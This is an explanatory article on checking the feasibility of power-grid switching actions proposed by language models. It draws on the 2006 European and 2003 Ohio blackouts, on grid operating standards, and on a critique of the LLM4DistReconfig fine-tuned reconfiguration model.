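# Feasibility checks on switching actions proposed by language models in critical infrastructure

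## Switching actions and what makes one feasible

A switching action opens or closes a switch or circuit breaker on a power network, which changes the paths along which electricity can flow. Control room operators choose these actions, sometimes with help from optimization software. Researchers now also ask language models, the programs behind chatbots, to propose them. A proposal can be well formed and still overload a line, cut off a town or leave the system one fault away from collapse. A feasibility check is meant to detect such problems before anyone moves a switch. An action is feasible if operators can carry it out without breaking a stated set of limits, so calling an action feasible means little unless those limits are specified. Water and gas networks have valves and railways have points, but nearly all the published work on language models and switching concerns electricity, as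 do the cases that follow.

### Buses, lines and breakers

The *Reliability Primer* (2024), by the staff of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), divides a power system into three parts. Generation produces electricity, transmission moves large amounts of it from the generators towards towns and cities, and distribution takes it to individual customers. Engineers represent the system as a graph whose points are buses. A bus is a set of conductors, usually rigid bars in a substation, where several circuits meet at the same voltage. Lines and transformers join the buses, and whatever draws power at a bus is its load.

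Switching devices make or break a circuit. The diagram shows each one only as open or closed, but they differ in how much current they can safely break. A circuit breaker, unlike simpler switches, can interrupt even the huge current of a short circuit, usually when tripped by a protective relay, a device that monitors the current for problems. Snohomish PUD's *Appendix II* (2020), the glossary of a switching manual from a public utility in Washington State, includes a type of underground cable connector that nobody may operate under load.

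Transmission networks are meshed, meaning they contain loops, so power can reach a bus by several paths, and if one path fails the others take over. Distribution networks are also built with loops, but utilities mostly run them radially, leaving certain switches open so that each customer is supplied along exactly one path. *Robust Distribution Network Reconfiguration Using Mapping-based Column-and-Constraint Generation* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives protection as the reason. On a radial feeder, the current into a fault comes from one direction, so the relays can be simple. The drawback is that a fault cuts off every customer beyond it until someone closes a tie, a normally open switch between two feeders.

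### Why operators switch

Much switching begins with a fault. A tree falls across a conductor, a relay trips the breaker, and the operator then opens switches on either side of the damage and closes a tie switch to restore power to the customers beyond it. For maintenance, operators plan similar steps in advance to keep equipment de-energized while people work on it. In dry, windy weather, utilities also switch off lines that might start a wildfire.

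Operators also switch when nothing is broken, to relieve an overloaded line or reduce energy losses. *Distribution network reconfiguration for operational objectives* (Mangelschots, Kerckhove and colleagues, 2024) simulates a modified piece of a Spanish distribution circuit with seven switches. Replacing two hand-operated switches with remotely controlled ones, so that the layout could change during the day, cut losses by 4.51% and violations of the voltage limits by 38.17%.

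Transmission operators, by contrast, have traditionally treated lines as something they do not control, except in an outage or for maintenance, as Fattahi, Lavaei and Atamturk (2017) observe in *A Bound Strengthening Method for Optimal Transmission Switching in Power Systems*. There is a case for changing this practice, because opening a line can increase the power the network delivers. Power divides between parallel paths in proportions fixed by the lines themselves, so a weak path can limit the flow on a strong one. Lehmann, Grastien and Van Hentenryck (2014), in *The Complexity of DC-Switching Problems*, give an example with one generator, one load and one bus between them. If power could flow wherever there was room, 34 units would reach the load. Only 16 do, because a line on the indirect path fills up first, and sending more power along the direct path would overload that line. Opening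 the indirect path raises the total to 30 units.

### The levels of feasibility

The limits on a switching action fall into levels, and an action that passes at one level may fail at the next. At the lowest level, the command must be well formed and name equipment that exists. For example, a command to close breaker 52 is invalid if the substation has no breaker 52. A program with an up-to-date equipment list can check this immediately.

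After the action, every bus with customers should also still have a path to a source, and only one path if the operator runs the network radially. A network with a single substation is radial when every bus connects to the substation and the number of closed lines equals the number of buses minus one. For example, a ring of five buses with the substation at bus 1 has lines 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5 and 5–1. Closing all five lines creates a loop. Opening any one line makes the network radial, but if two or more are open, at least one bus loses supply. Only five of the 32 ways to set the lines are therefore radial.

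It is tempting to check the count and leave it at that. But add a sixth line to the ring, from bus 3 to bus 5, and close only 1–2, 3–4, 4–5 and 3–5. That makes four closed lines for five buses, which is the right number, and yet buses 3, 4 and 5 now sit in a loop of their own with no substation. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *On the Radiality Constraints for Distribution System Restoration and Reconfiguration Problems*, showed that a widely used set of formulas for keeping an optimizer's answers radial has just this hole. The formulas get the count right and do not guarantee the connection. In simulated restorations after outages, with several power sources on the network, they failed to give a radial layout in 68 of 300 scenarios on a 32-bus network and in 39 of 300 on a 123-bus one. (With several substations, each at the root of its own tree, the count becomes buses minus roots.)

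A connected network can still have overloaded lines. To find them one needs a power flow, which is the calculation of voltages and flows for a given network, load and generation. The DC version is a linear approximation. It takes its name from direct-current circuits, whose equations have the same form, although the grid itself runs on alternating current. Each bus has a voltage angle θ, which is the timing of its voltage wave relative to the other buses, and the flow on a closed line between buses 1 and 2 is

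f = B(θ₁ − θ₂)

where B, the susceptance, is a fixed property of the line. An open line carries nothing, whatever the angles at its ends. At every bus, generation minus load must equal the flow out minus the flow in. Kocuk, Jeon and colleagues (2014), in *A Cycle-Based Formulation and Valid Inequalities for DC Power Transmission Problems*, write the limits out in the same way: the flow on each line, in either direction, must not exceed its rating.

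Now suppose that three lines, each rated at 100 MW, connect a power station to a town that draws 180 MW. The lines run between the same two buses, so the angle difference across each is the same, and they have the same B. Each therefore carries 60 MW. When an operator opens one for maintenance, the angle difference grows by half and the other two lines carry 90 MW each. The action passes the DC check with 10 MW to spare on each line.

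However, as Lehmann and colleagues note, the DC model sets every voltage magnitude to its nominal value and ignores resistance and reactive power, the part of the power that moves back and forth in each cycle without doing any net work. A DC check can therefore never detect a low voltage. This might matter in the example, because the reactive power that a line absorbs grows roughly with the square of its current. Two lines at 90 MW absorb about 50% more than three lines at 60 MW, so the voltage in the town may sag. An AC power flow also calculates the voltages, and the checker can compare them with a permitted band, which for Mangelschots and colleagues runs from 0.95 to 1.05 times the nominal value. The AC equations are nonlinear, so a solver starts from a guess and corrects it repeatedly. Sometimes it never reaches a solution, which may mean that the network has no workable operating point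 or only that the guess was bad. Kocuk and colleagues cite earlier work in which switching plans from the DC equations were not accurate enough for AC operation, a problem that also arises with wildfire shutoffs.

Even if the voltages in the town are fine, the operator still has to check N-1 security, which is the ability to stay within limits after the loss of any single element. Before the maintenance, losing one line would have left 90 MW on each of the other two. With one line already open, losing a second puts all 180 MW on a line rated at 100 MW. A relay may well trip that line too, which would leave the town without power. Three such lines can securely carry 200 MW between them, but two can securely carry only 100 MW, so the action fails the check when the town's demand is 180 MW. The same action would pass on a quiet night with a demand of 95 MW.

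The system is now in the alert state, as defined in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), which governs the operation of transmission systems in the EU. In this state, the system is within its limits, but a contingency (the loss of an element, from a list the operator keeps) would break them, and the available remedies would not be enough. Because of the last condition, the opening might be acceptable if the town had its own power station that could pick up 80 MW in time. Operators find such states by running contingency analysis, which simulates the losses on the list. Anderson, Kincic and colleagues (2024), in a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory report on control-room tools, list real-time contingency analysis among the tools that transmission operators, and the reliability coordinators who oversee them, have to run. A radial feeder fails any N-1 test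 by design, since the loss of a closed line cuts off whatever lies beyond it, so the useful check for a feeder is how fast the operator can restore supply.

All the calculations so far describe a network that has settled, but they don't show whether it will settle. After a sudden change, the generators may swing out of step with one another, or the frequency or voltage may become unstable, and engineers need a simulation over time to check for this. Switching also changes how much current flows into a short circuit. The breaker cannot interrupt the current if it is too large, and an overcurrent relay, which trips only above its setting, does not trip if it is too small. Suppose that in the five-bus ring line 3–4 is normally open, so that the breaker at the head of line 1–2 serves buses 2 and 3. If 3–4 is then closed and 4–5 opened, the same breaker serves three buses on a longer feeder, where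 a fault at the far end draws less current. A relay setting that was right before the switching may be wrong afterwards, even though the layout is still radial. Bonneville Power Administration's *Switching and Clearance Procedure* (2024), the rulebook of a federal transmission operator in the US Pacific Northwest, requires staff to check the relays and stability control schemes that the switching affects before they write the order.

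The last level is the sequence of moves. A single action on paper often takes several moves in the field, and every layout in between has to be safe. In the ring with 3–4 open, an operator who wants to feed bus 3 from the other side has to end with 3–4 closed and 2–3 open. The first and last layouts are both radial. If the crew opens 2–3 first, bus 3 loses power until someone closes 3–4, which may take a while if the switches are hand-operated and miles apart. If the crew closes 3–4 first, customers notice nothing, but all five lines are closed until 2–3 opens, and a fault during that time would draw current from both sides, through relays set up for current from only one. Utilities often accept a brief loop like this where the equipment allows it, but Snohomish PUD's *Distribution Switching Devices and Equipment* (2019) bars staff from using load-break elbows, a kind of cable connector,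 to make or separate a tie between two substations. A checker that looks only at the final layout passes both orders.

The same manual gives a more dangerous example. To take a voltage regulator out of service, an employee closes a bypass switch around it and then opens the switches on either side. The regulator must first be in its neutral position, where the voltages on its two sides are equal. Otherwise the bypass connects two points at different voltages, and the resulting currents can injure the employee and destroy the equipment. The final layout is the same whether or not the employee set the regulator to neutral first.

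A power flow calculation also leaves out the people working on the equipment. At Bonneville, workers need a clearance before they approach any high-voltage equipment that closing a switch could make live, and the switches that isolate them carry "Do Not Operate" tags. A proposal to close one of those switches could pass every electrical check and kill someone. The rulebook's other precautions mostly concern the order of steps and unexpected conditions. The person doing the switching follows the steps in the written order, checks that the breakers are open before touching the isolating switches, and stops to consult if a switch is in an unexpected position.

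### Finding a good action and checking one

A circuit with n switches has 2ⁿ possible layouts. The Spanish circuit had seven switches and therefore 128 layouts. Only 14 of these were radial, so Mangelschots and colleagues could run power flows on all 14. Testing every layout soon becomes impractical as the number of switches grows. A computer testing a thousand layouts a second would need about twelve days for 30 switches and more than 35,000 years for 50.

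There is good reason to think that no method can always find the best switching action quickly, without searching through a large number of options. Kocuk and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether opening any set of lines would bring a DC network within its limits, even with one generator and one load. NP-complete means, roughly, that a proposed answer is quick to check but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Their proof builds an old puzzle into a grid. The puzzle gives a list of whole numbers and asks whether some of them add up exactly to a target. In the grid, each number becomes a path that can be open or closed. The ratings of the other lines force a fixed angle difference across these paths, so each closed path carries a flow equal to its number divided by the target, and the load gets its full supply only if those flows add up to exactly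 one. A method that always found a feasible set of lines quickly would therefore solve the puzzle quickly too. Lehmann and colleagues found that, on the usual assumption that NP-complete problems have no fast solution, no fast method can even guarantee a result within any constant factor of the best.

These results describe the worst case, and real grids may be easier to handle. Kocuk and colleagues note that rules of thumb for choosing lines to open have already shown significant savings. But computing time remains a problem. Wang and colleagues used a personal computer to search for the radial layout with the lowest losses. With the same commercial solver, the faster of their two sound methods took 2.55 seconds on a 32-bus network and nearly two hours on a 201-bus one.

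Checking a switching action takes far less computation than searching for the best one. Once the switches and generator outputs are fixed, the DC power flow is a set of linear equations. If the operator can still adjust the generators, the check becomes a linear program, which computers also solve efficiently. An N-1 check on a network of 1,000 elements takes about 1,001 power flows, far less work than searching 2¹⁰⁰⁰ layouts. This difference is the main reason to consider an unreliable proposer, whether it is an optimizer, a person or a language model. A few bad suggestions do little harm if each takes only one quick check to reject. This argument is strongest for power flows. It is weaker for stability simulations, which take longer, and for crew safety, which depends on facts that no equation contains. A check also doesn't measure how good an action is, and a feasible action can be much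 worse than one that nobody proposed.

### Language models and the four steps

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue a given text with what is likely to come next. Given a description of the five-bus ring, it may well answer, in the correct format, that the operator should close 3–4 and open 2–3, because it has learned what such orders look like. Generating this answer does not enforce f = B(θ₁ − θ₂) on any line. The model may have picked up regularities that make its suggestions good more often than not, and it can work through some of the arithmetic in writing. It can also write or call a power-flow program and read the result, but then the program solves the network equations. The wording of a proposal is not evidence of whether it would overload a line, since the model can write either kind of order fluently.

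Proposed actions therefore need a separate check. A constraint checker is deterministic software that tests a proposed action against stated limits. It becomes a gate when no action can reach the equipment without passing it. Its results are only as reliable as its two inputs, the network model and the state estimate. The network model is the operator's computer model of the grid, which some papers call a digital twin. The state estimate is the best current picture of voltages and flows, which software computes from measurements and the network model.

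A switching action goes through a chain of four steps: a proposer suggests it, a constraint checker tests it, a person in the control room approves or refuses it, and remote controls or a crew carry it out. In near-real-time use, the chain has to fit within the operating cycle, usually seconds to a few minutes. Each step varies across the cases. In some, the language model only picks from a list, and in others it writes the whole plan. The checker may test only for loops or run a full AC power flow, and it may be a mandatory gate or a tool the model can choose to call. Some chains include no person. In two of the worst blackouts on record, the checking step failed with no language model involved.

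## Two blackouts in which security checks were skipped or unavailable

People chose the actions in the European disturbance of 4 November 2006 and the North American blackout of 14 August 2003 without any language models, and they used ordinary power-flow software for whatever checks they ran. In Germany in 2006, control room staff opened a major line without calculating whether the network would still be N-1 secure. Half an hour later, they tried to relieve an overloaded line with a switching action that, according to later simulations, added to the overload. In Ohio in 2003, the tools for detecting such dangers had failed, and some of the people relying on them did not know it.

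### The opening of the Conneforde-Diele line

The main account of the 2006 disturbance is the *Final Report* by UCTE, the association of transmission operators in continental Europe. On 18 September, the Meyerwerft shipyard asked E.ON Netz, a German transmission operator, to switch off the double-circuit 380 kV line between Conneforde and Diele at 01:00 on 5 November. This would let the ship *Norwegian Pearl* travel down the river Ems to the North Sea. Several similar requests in earlier years had caused no problems.

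The checks on this plan were reasonable. E.ON Netz ran an analysis with standard planning data, found no violation of N-1 security in its network and gave provisional approval on 27 October. It also told the neighbouring operators, RWE TSO in Germany and TenneT in the Netherlands, about the plan. Their own N-1 analyses showed heavily loaded but secure grids. TenneT and E.ON Netz then agreed to cut the transmission capacity available across their border by 350 MW from midnight to 06:00 on 5 November.

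Around noon on 3 November, the shipyard asked for the line to be switched off three hours earlier, at 22:00 on 4 November. The same switching action would now take place under different network conditions. The auction rules no longer allowed a reduction in cross-border trade for that evening, so the 350 MW of relief was no longer available. E.ON Netz agreed provisionally but did not tell its neighbours about the new time until 19:00 on 4 November. The forecast file it sent to other European operators on the evening of 3 November did not show the planned disconnection.

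UCTE's account of how E.ON Netz checked the new switching time is slightly inconsistent. One chapter refers to a new analysis that found no N-1 violation, but the chapter on causes describes only an "empirical" evaluation, meaning a judgement from experience, and no contingency analysis.

The same thing happened on the evening itself. At 21:29, E.ON Netz ran a power flow calculation that showed no violated limits but did not simulate the loss of any element. The staff assumed that the network would stay N-1 secure, although company rules required dispatchers to check this before opening the line. They switched off one circuit at 21:38 and the other at 21:39. Unlike most other UCTE operators, E.ON Netz had no software in its control centre that ran contingency analysis automatically, so nothing corrected the assumption afterwards.

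UCTE's investigators later ran the missing calculation on a snapshot of the network from 21:30. The critical line connected E.ON Netz's Landesbergen substation to RWE TSO's Wehrendorf substation, and its flow had risen by more than 600 MW when the Conneforde-Diele line opened. In the simulation, losing either the Bechterdissen-Elsen or the Elsen-Twistetal line raised the current on the Landesbergen-Wehrendorf line enough for a relay to disconnect it immediately. Opening the Conneforde-Diele line was therefore infeasible if N-1 security counts as a limit.

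RWE TSO ran an N-1 analysis at 21:30 with the Conneforde-Diele line out, and its grid passed. TenneT also considered its own grid secure, and both companies agreed to the switching. However, RWE TSO's analysis left out possible outages inside the E.ON Netz network, where the two dangerous lines were. No UCTE rule specified how far beyond its own network an operator had to look. Both neighbours had sound reasons to approve the switching based on their own equipment, but nobody had checked the combined network.

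### Different limits at the two ends of a line

At 21:41, two minutes after the opening, RWE TSO warned E.ON Netz about a limit of 1,795 amperes (A) on the Landesbergen-Wehrendorf line. The two companies had different settings for their ends of it, which UCTE lists as follows:

| Current limit | Landesbergen (E.ON Netz) | Wehrendorf (RWE TSO) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady-state capacity | 2,000 A | 2,000 A |
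| Warning | 1,000 A and 2,000 A | 1,795 A |
| Highest accepted value | 2,550 A, for at most an hour | 1,995 A |
| Relay disconnects the line | 3,000 A | 2,100 A |

Either relay can disconnect the line, so the real limit was 2,100 A. E.ON Netz said its dispatchers did not know the Wehrendorf settings. RWE TSO said it had supplied them in a routine data exchange, most recently in September 2003, and UCTE adds that RWE TSO mentioned them again in a phone call that evening. The investigators relied on the companies' accounts and did not audit them. UCTE's *Interim Report* (2006) had already found that E.ON Netz paid no specific attention to the difference between the relay settings, even though the line was carrying a very high flow.

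This could have made the check give the wrong result even if E.ON Netz had run it. The company's rules allowed a flow to exceed the alarm value by up to 25% for a short time while dispatchers arranged a remedy. If the N-1 analysis had predicted 2,300 A on the line after the loss of another line, the flow would have been within that allowance above the 2,000 A alarm value and far below the 3,000 A at which the Landesbergen relay would act. A checker using only those values would have approved the opening, although the relay at Wehrendorf would have tripped the line.

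### The busbar coupling at Landesbergen

For almost half an hour after the opening, E.ON Netz saw no immediate need for redispatch (changing power stations' output to alter the flows). Schedules for generation and trade change around 22:00, and the flow on the Landesbergen-Wehrendorf line began to climb. UCTE describes the shift as normal for that time of night. Between 22:05 and 22:07 the current passed RWE TSO's warning value, and at 22:08 RWE TSO called to ask for urgent action.

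By then, redispatch, which needed at least 15 minutes, would have taken too long. German law also required operators to try switching, which has no direct cost, before paying for changes in generation. The dispatchers decided to couple two busbars at Landesbergen. E.ON Netz normally ran the busbars separately to limit the short-circuit current when the Robert Frank 4 power station was running, but the station was off that evening.

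Again estimating from experience, the E.ON Netz dispatchers expected the coupling to reduce the current on the line by about 80 A. They ran no power flow, and in the rush they did not consult RWE TSO. They coupled the busbars at 22:10:11, and two seconds later the relay at Wehrendorf disconnected the line. In UCTE's simulation, the coupling increased the current by 67 A, or about 50 MW, so the dispatchers' estimate had the wrong sign and was off by almost 150 A. The 67 A figure was calculated from a model of the network as it stood at 22:00, not metered, but it fits the timing of the trip well.

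The DC equations help explain how experienced people could get the sign wrong. Separate busbars each have their own voltage angle, and coupling them brings both to one angle somewhere in between. If the busbar that feeds the Wehrendorf line starts with the smaller angle, coupling raises its angle and, by f = B(θ₁ − θ₂), the flow to Wehrendorf; if it starts with the larger angle, both fall. Which busbar has the larger angle depends on the generation, the load and the other lines in the area. A dispatcher can hardly work this out by eye, but a power flow calculation gives it directly.

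UCTE does not count the coupling as a cause of the disturbance, because the network was already insecure. That seems fair, since a small further rise in the flow, or the loss of one more line, could have had the same result. A power flow calculation at 22:09 would have been enough to reject the coupling, but it would not have identified a better action, and almost no quick options remained. The check before 21:38 mattered most, because the dispatchers could still have left the line closed.

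After the Landesbergen-Wehrendorf line tripped, its power moved to other lines, which overloaded and tripped too. By 22:10:28, about 15 seconds after the first trip, the network had split into three areas: west, north-east and south-east. ERGEG, a group of European energy regulators that investigated separately, also traced the disturbance to northern Germany and described the same split.

The western area, from Portugal to part of Germany, had been importing almost 9,000 MW from the east. Without that power, the frequency fell in eight seconds from the normal 50 Hz to about 49 Hz. Small generators, including 60% of the area's wind power, then disconnected automatically, which made the shortage worse. To stop the fall, relays and operators cut off about 17,000 MW of demand, and more than 15 million households lost power. The north-east had a surplus, which raised its frequency to about 51.4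 Hz. Operators rejoined the three areas in 38 minutes and restored normal conditions in less than two hours. UCTE credits the automatic disconnections and operators' manual actions with preventing a blackout of the whole continent.

### Failed tools in Ohio in 2003

The 2003 blackout started around Cleveland and Akron, where FirstEnergy operated the grid and the Midwest ISO (MISO) was its reliability coordinator. *August 14th Blackout*, the official investigation by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, reports that FirstEnergy's alarms failed that afternoon and that MISO's state estimator and contingency analysis were effectively out of service from 12:15 until 16:04. The cascade began about two minutes later.

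MISO normally computed a state estimate every five minutes and used it as the starting point for its contingency analysis. At about 12:15, the estimate differed from the measurements by more than the permitted error. An Indiana line was out of service, but the estimator did not yet receive its status automatically, so the network model still had it in service.

Suppose that, in the three-line example from the previous section, one of the lines between the power station and the town is open but the model has it closed. Meters on the other two lines read 90 MW each. In the model, all three lines have the same angle difference and therefore the same flow, so these readings imply another 90 MW on the open line and 270 MW arriving in the town. But the meter in the town reads 180 MW. No choice of voltages and angles fits all the readings, so the estimator either finds no solution or returns one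 with a large error.

To work on the problem, an analyst at MISO turned off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes. He corrected the line's status and had a good estimate by 13:00 and a contingency analysis by 13:07, but he forgot to turn the trigger back on and went to lunch. Someone noticed at about 14:40 and restored the trigger, but the estimator failed again because a tree had tripped another line, Stuart-Atlanta in southern Ohio, at 14:02. That line was in another coordinator's area, and its status was not linked to MISO's model either.

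At 15:09, a MISO operator told the engineer working on the problem that Stuart-Atlanta was in service. The engineer spent about 20 more minutes looking for a solution on that basis, until the operator phoned the other coordinator and learned that the line had tripped. With the status corrected, the estimator worked, and contingency analysis produced results at 15:41. The loss of Stuart-Atlanta contributed to the blackout only by disabling MISO's check, since the task force found that it had no significant effect on flows or voltages in FirstEnergy's area.

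The failure at FirstEnergy was harder to notice. Its alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14, and operators received no error message because the system had no alarm for this kind of failure. The rest of the control system mostly kept collecting valid data, but operators relied on alarms to direct their attention to it, and the stall looked the same to them as a period with no problems.

When the main server failed at 14:41, its programs, including the stalled alarm program, moved to a standby computer, which failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08, and its diagnostics showed every process running. The alarms were still frozen, but the technicians did not check with the control room that the alarms worked. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids, found that more than 90 minutes passed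 before the operators began to suspect the alarm software.

At 14:32, a neighbouring utility called FirstEnergy about a line that had tripped and reclosed, which could have corrected the operators' view of the grid. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for the line and dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. A working contingency analysis might have given a clearer warning, but FirstEnergy did not routinely run one. It ran none after a 597 MW generating unit tripped at 13:31, and none after an important transmission line tripped at 15:05, partly because its operators did not know that the line was out. The task force's simulations showed that the system was no longer N-1 secure from 15:05.

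In a box on the tools available to others, the task force reports that MISO's screens showed several hundred contingency violations at around 15:00, some of them in FirstEnergy's system. This is hard to reconcile with the estimator not solving at the time. If the box is right, MISO's operators had a long list of warnings and still did not act on the danger in Ohio, so a checker can fail by producing too many warnings to use, as well as by producing none.

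### What operating rules now require

NERC's standards have since become mandatory. The main one for transmission operators, *TOP-001-6*, took effect on 1 April 2024, according to the *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2024) from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce the standards. It requires each operator to ensure that a real-time assessment is performed at least once every 30 minutes, covering present conditions and what would happen after a contingency. Reliability coordinators have the same 30-minute duty under a companion standard, and NERC also requires them to notify affected operators when an assessment shows that a limit will be exceeded.

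The time allowed for a correction depends on the limit. If an assessment or live monitoring shows that the network exceeds an ordinary operating limit, the operator must start its plan for correcting the problem, but TOP-001-6 sets no single deadline in minutes for finishing. The standard is stricter about interconnection reliability operating limits, whose violation could lead to instability or cascading outages. Each has a maximum time, called Tv, that the network may stay outside it. ps-wiki's power systems reference page *Interconnection Reliability Operating Limit* defines Tv as no longer than 30 minutes.

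Several other requirements address failures like those of 2003 and 2006. Where two operating limits differ, the operator must use the more restrictive one. On the Landesbergen-Wehrendorf line in 2006, that would have been RWE TSO's limit. Operators must also report planned outages of their monitoring and assessment tools, and unplanned ones that last 30 minutes or more. They can report an unplanned outage only if they notice it, and in 2003 nobody in FirstEnergy's control room noticed theirs for most of the afternoon.

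Operators must still meet the 30-minute requirement when a tool fails. NERC's *TOP-001-3 R13 and IRO-008-2 R4 Real-time Assessments*, guidance written for earlier versions of the standards, covers how to complete an assessment when contingency analysis, or even the whole control system, is unavailable. NERC's *Real-time Assessments* (2021), a presentation on a joint review with FERC, recommends deciding in advance when to change to the alternative method, for example after 10 or 15 minutes, and practising the change.

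NERC is still revising what the assessments must include. *Reliability Compliance Update* (Mali, 2026) describes a project to extend operational assessments and real-time monitoring to solar, wind and battery plants that connect through power electronics, and to the combined effect of small generators connected to distribution networks. In 2006, most of the European operators had no live data from such small generators, many of which disconnected when the frequency fell.

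The EU regulation on system operation (current consolidated text March 2021) requires contingency analysis at least every 15 minutes. The analysis has to take account of remedial actions, the measures an operator can use to bring the network back within its limits. This can make a network look safer than it is if a remedy doesn't work. The Landesbergen coupling would have been such a remedy, and after the disturbance UCTE recommended that operators regularly test their remedies by numerical simulation. The regulation also requires an operator whose remedial action affects its neighbours to assess the consequences with them, inside and outside its own area. The *Methodology for coordinating operational security analysis* (2019), from ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, sets out common rules for this kind of joint analysis.

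These intervals would have had different effects in 2006. Suppose that E.ON Netz had completed a full assessment at 21:29, before it opened the line. With a 30-minute interval, the next assessment would have been due at 21:59, 11 minutes before the Landesbergen-Wehrendorf line tripped. That would have been too late for redispatch, which took at least 15 minutes. With a 15-minute interval, the next assessment would have been due at 21:44, 26 minutes before the trip.

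In both cases, the network would have been insecure for some time before anyone was required to calculate whether it was secure. TOP-001-6 does not require a study before each switching action, and the EU's 15-minute interval applies regardless of what the operator switches in between. E.ON Netz's internal rule was better because it required an N-1 check before the line was opened, but it relied on the dispatchers to follow it, and they opened the breakers without the check. A gate would have kept the breakers closed until the calculation had run, but the calculation would still have needed the 2,100 A setting from Wehrendorf to give the right answer.

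## LLM4DistReconfig: a fine-tuned model that reconfigures distribution feeders

At Landesbergen in 2006, the dispatchers estimated the effect of a switching action from experience, without running a power flow calculation. A language model that proposes switching actions without a simulator does something similar, since its answers come from patterns in its training examples. *LLM4DistReconfig* (Christou, Islam and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to distribution feeders. The team, mostly at New York University, fine-tuned versions of Llama, Meta's family of openly available language models, by training them further on examples of a single task. The models had to name the lines that should be open to minimize the feeder's energy losses.

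### Training data and prompts

Real feeder models are hard to obtain, so the team used five standard test feeders, with 33, 37, 69, 84 and 136 buses. They varied the demand using meter readings from London households, simulated each case and used a conventional optimization algorithm to find the best layout. This gave 17,520 examples per feeder, the number of half-hours in a year. A model trained on these examples can at best reproduce the optimizer's answers. The main model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, was trained on only the 33-, 69- and 84-bus feeders.

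Each prompt lists the number of buses, the lines, the open lines, the voltages, the loads and the present energy loss. The model must return the new open lines, voltages and loss. Early answers contained loops and nonexistent lines, so the team added instructions to use only the listed lines, keep the network connected and free of loops, and have one fewer closed line than buses. The model should also keep the present layout if the new one would lose more energy, although it can only predict the new loss.

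To shorten the prompts, the team left out the impedances, which determine how much voltage and energy a current loses along each line. They argued that impedances have little effect on the best layout. This is hard to accept, because the quantity that the optimizer minimizes is

energy loss = Σ sₑIₑ²Rₑ

where sₑ is 1 if line e is closed and 0 if it is open, Iₑ is its current and Rₑ is its resistance. On a familiar feeder, the model can pick up the effect of the resistances from the examples, since they are the same every time. On a new feeder it cannot. The voltages in the prompt say something about the closed lines, but an open line carries no current, so nothing in the prompt indicates how much energy it would lose once closed.

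### Penalties for loops and disconnected parts

During training, software adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss (unrelated to energy loss), which measures how far its output is from the example answer. Christou and colleagues added three penalties to the usual loss, L_reg:

L_total = L_reg + λ₁L_cycle + λ₂L_subgraph + λ₃L_subconfig

L_cycle is the number of loops in the proposed layout. L_subgraph is k − 1, where k is the number of separate parts. L_subconfig is the number of lines that the model opens and the optimizer does not. The λs are weights. The team divided the first penalty by the number of lines in the feeder and the other two by the number of lines the model named. They set all three penalties to 1 for any "improper" answer, meaning one that had the wrong format or broke the stated constraints.

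Suppose the best layout for the five-bus ring with the extra line 3–5 opens 3–4 and 5–1. If the model opens 2–3 and 5–1 instead, buses 3, 4 and 5 form a loop with no substation. This layout has one loop, one extra part and one wrong line, so the scaled penalties are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/2.

The team first tested these changes on Llama 2, an older model with 7 billion parameters. With an early set of instructions, 481 of 500 test answers were improper. Better instructions cut this to 331, and the penalties cut it further to 208. Training for ten epochs (passes through the training data) instead of one cut it to 24.

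It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the penalties. Training adjusts each of the model's parameters according to how a slight change in it would affect the loss. Such slight changes don't alter the number of loops in a finished answer, so simply adding that number to the loss has no effect on training. The paper describes no way around this. It also reports no result for ten epochs without the penalties, so longer training may explain most of the improvement.

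### Results on familiar and unfamiliar feeders

The appendix gives the number of improper answers from the Llama 3.1 model, out of 500 for each feeder:

| Feeder | Used in training | 10 epochs | 20 epochs | 30 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 buses | Yes | 31 | 3 | 26 |
| 69 buses | Yes | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 84 buses | Yes | 13 | 0 | 4 |
| 37 buses | No | 79 | 5 | 213 |
| 136 buses | No | 414 | 456 | 174 |

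After 20 epochs, the model did about as well on the unfamiliar 37-bus feeder as on the familiar ones, but after ten more, 43% of its answers were improper. The team suspects that the model overfitted, learning the details of the training feeders so closely that it did worse on a different one. They suggest that larger networks do benefit from longer training.

A simpler explanation for the 136-bus results may be that the extra training taught the model to finish the list of voltages without teaching it anything about the network. An answer for this feeder has to list 136 voltages, which makes it much longer than any in the training data. Models that gave many improper answers took up to 887 seconds per answer, compared with 216 seconds for the 30-epoch model, which suggests that they often kept writing without finishing in the required format. The average number of extra disconnected parts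 in the model's 136-bus layouts rose from 2.50 after 10 epochs to 4.18 after 20 and 5.65 after 30, so the model with the fewest improper answers on this feeder would have left the most parts of it without supply.

It is also hard to tell how often the model found the best layout. An appendix column for open lines that differ from the optimizer's lists 5 for the 33- and 69-bus feeders, 13 for the 84-bus feeder and 21 for the 136-bus feeder, with the same values after 10, 20 and 30 epochs. These could be counts out of 500 answers, which would be an excellent result. But they also exactly match the numbers of normally open lines in the standard versions of these feeders, so the column may instead give the number of wrong lines in an answer, perhaps the worst one, or the comparison may have been faulty.

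A utility's existing feeder can become unfamiliar to the model when crews build lines, take them out for maintenance or move the normally open points. The 37- and 136-bus tests don't show how much changing one line would affect the model, but in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?*, Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues (2026) tested a closer case. They fine-tuned language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters to choose generator outputs and voltages on small transmission networks. When they removed one line, the share of well-formed answers fell noticeably on every network.

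A utility could retrain the model after each change in layout, but 30 epochs took Christou and colleagues 285 hours on one graphics processor. The right amount of training also differed between feeders, so the utility would have to test the retrained model on solved examples of the new layout. It would need the conventional optimizer to produce those examples, and that optimizer could have proposed the switching itself.

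### Filtering one answer

The system filters each answer before showing it to the user. One of the paper's sample answers, for the 33-bus feeder, opens lines 14–15, 32–33, 7–8, 25–29 and 11–10. The filter first cleans up stray characters and searches the text for a list of open lines, a list of voltages and an energy loss, all of which this answer has. It then checks that every open line is on the feeder's list, so it has to treat 11–10 and 10–11 as the same line.

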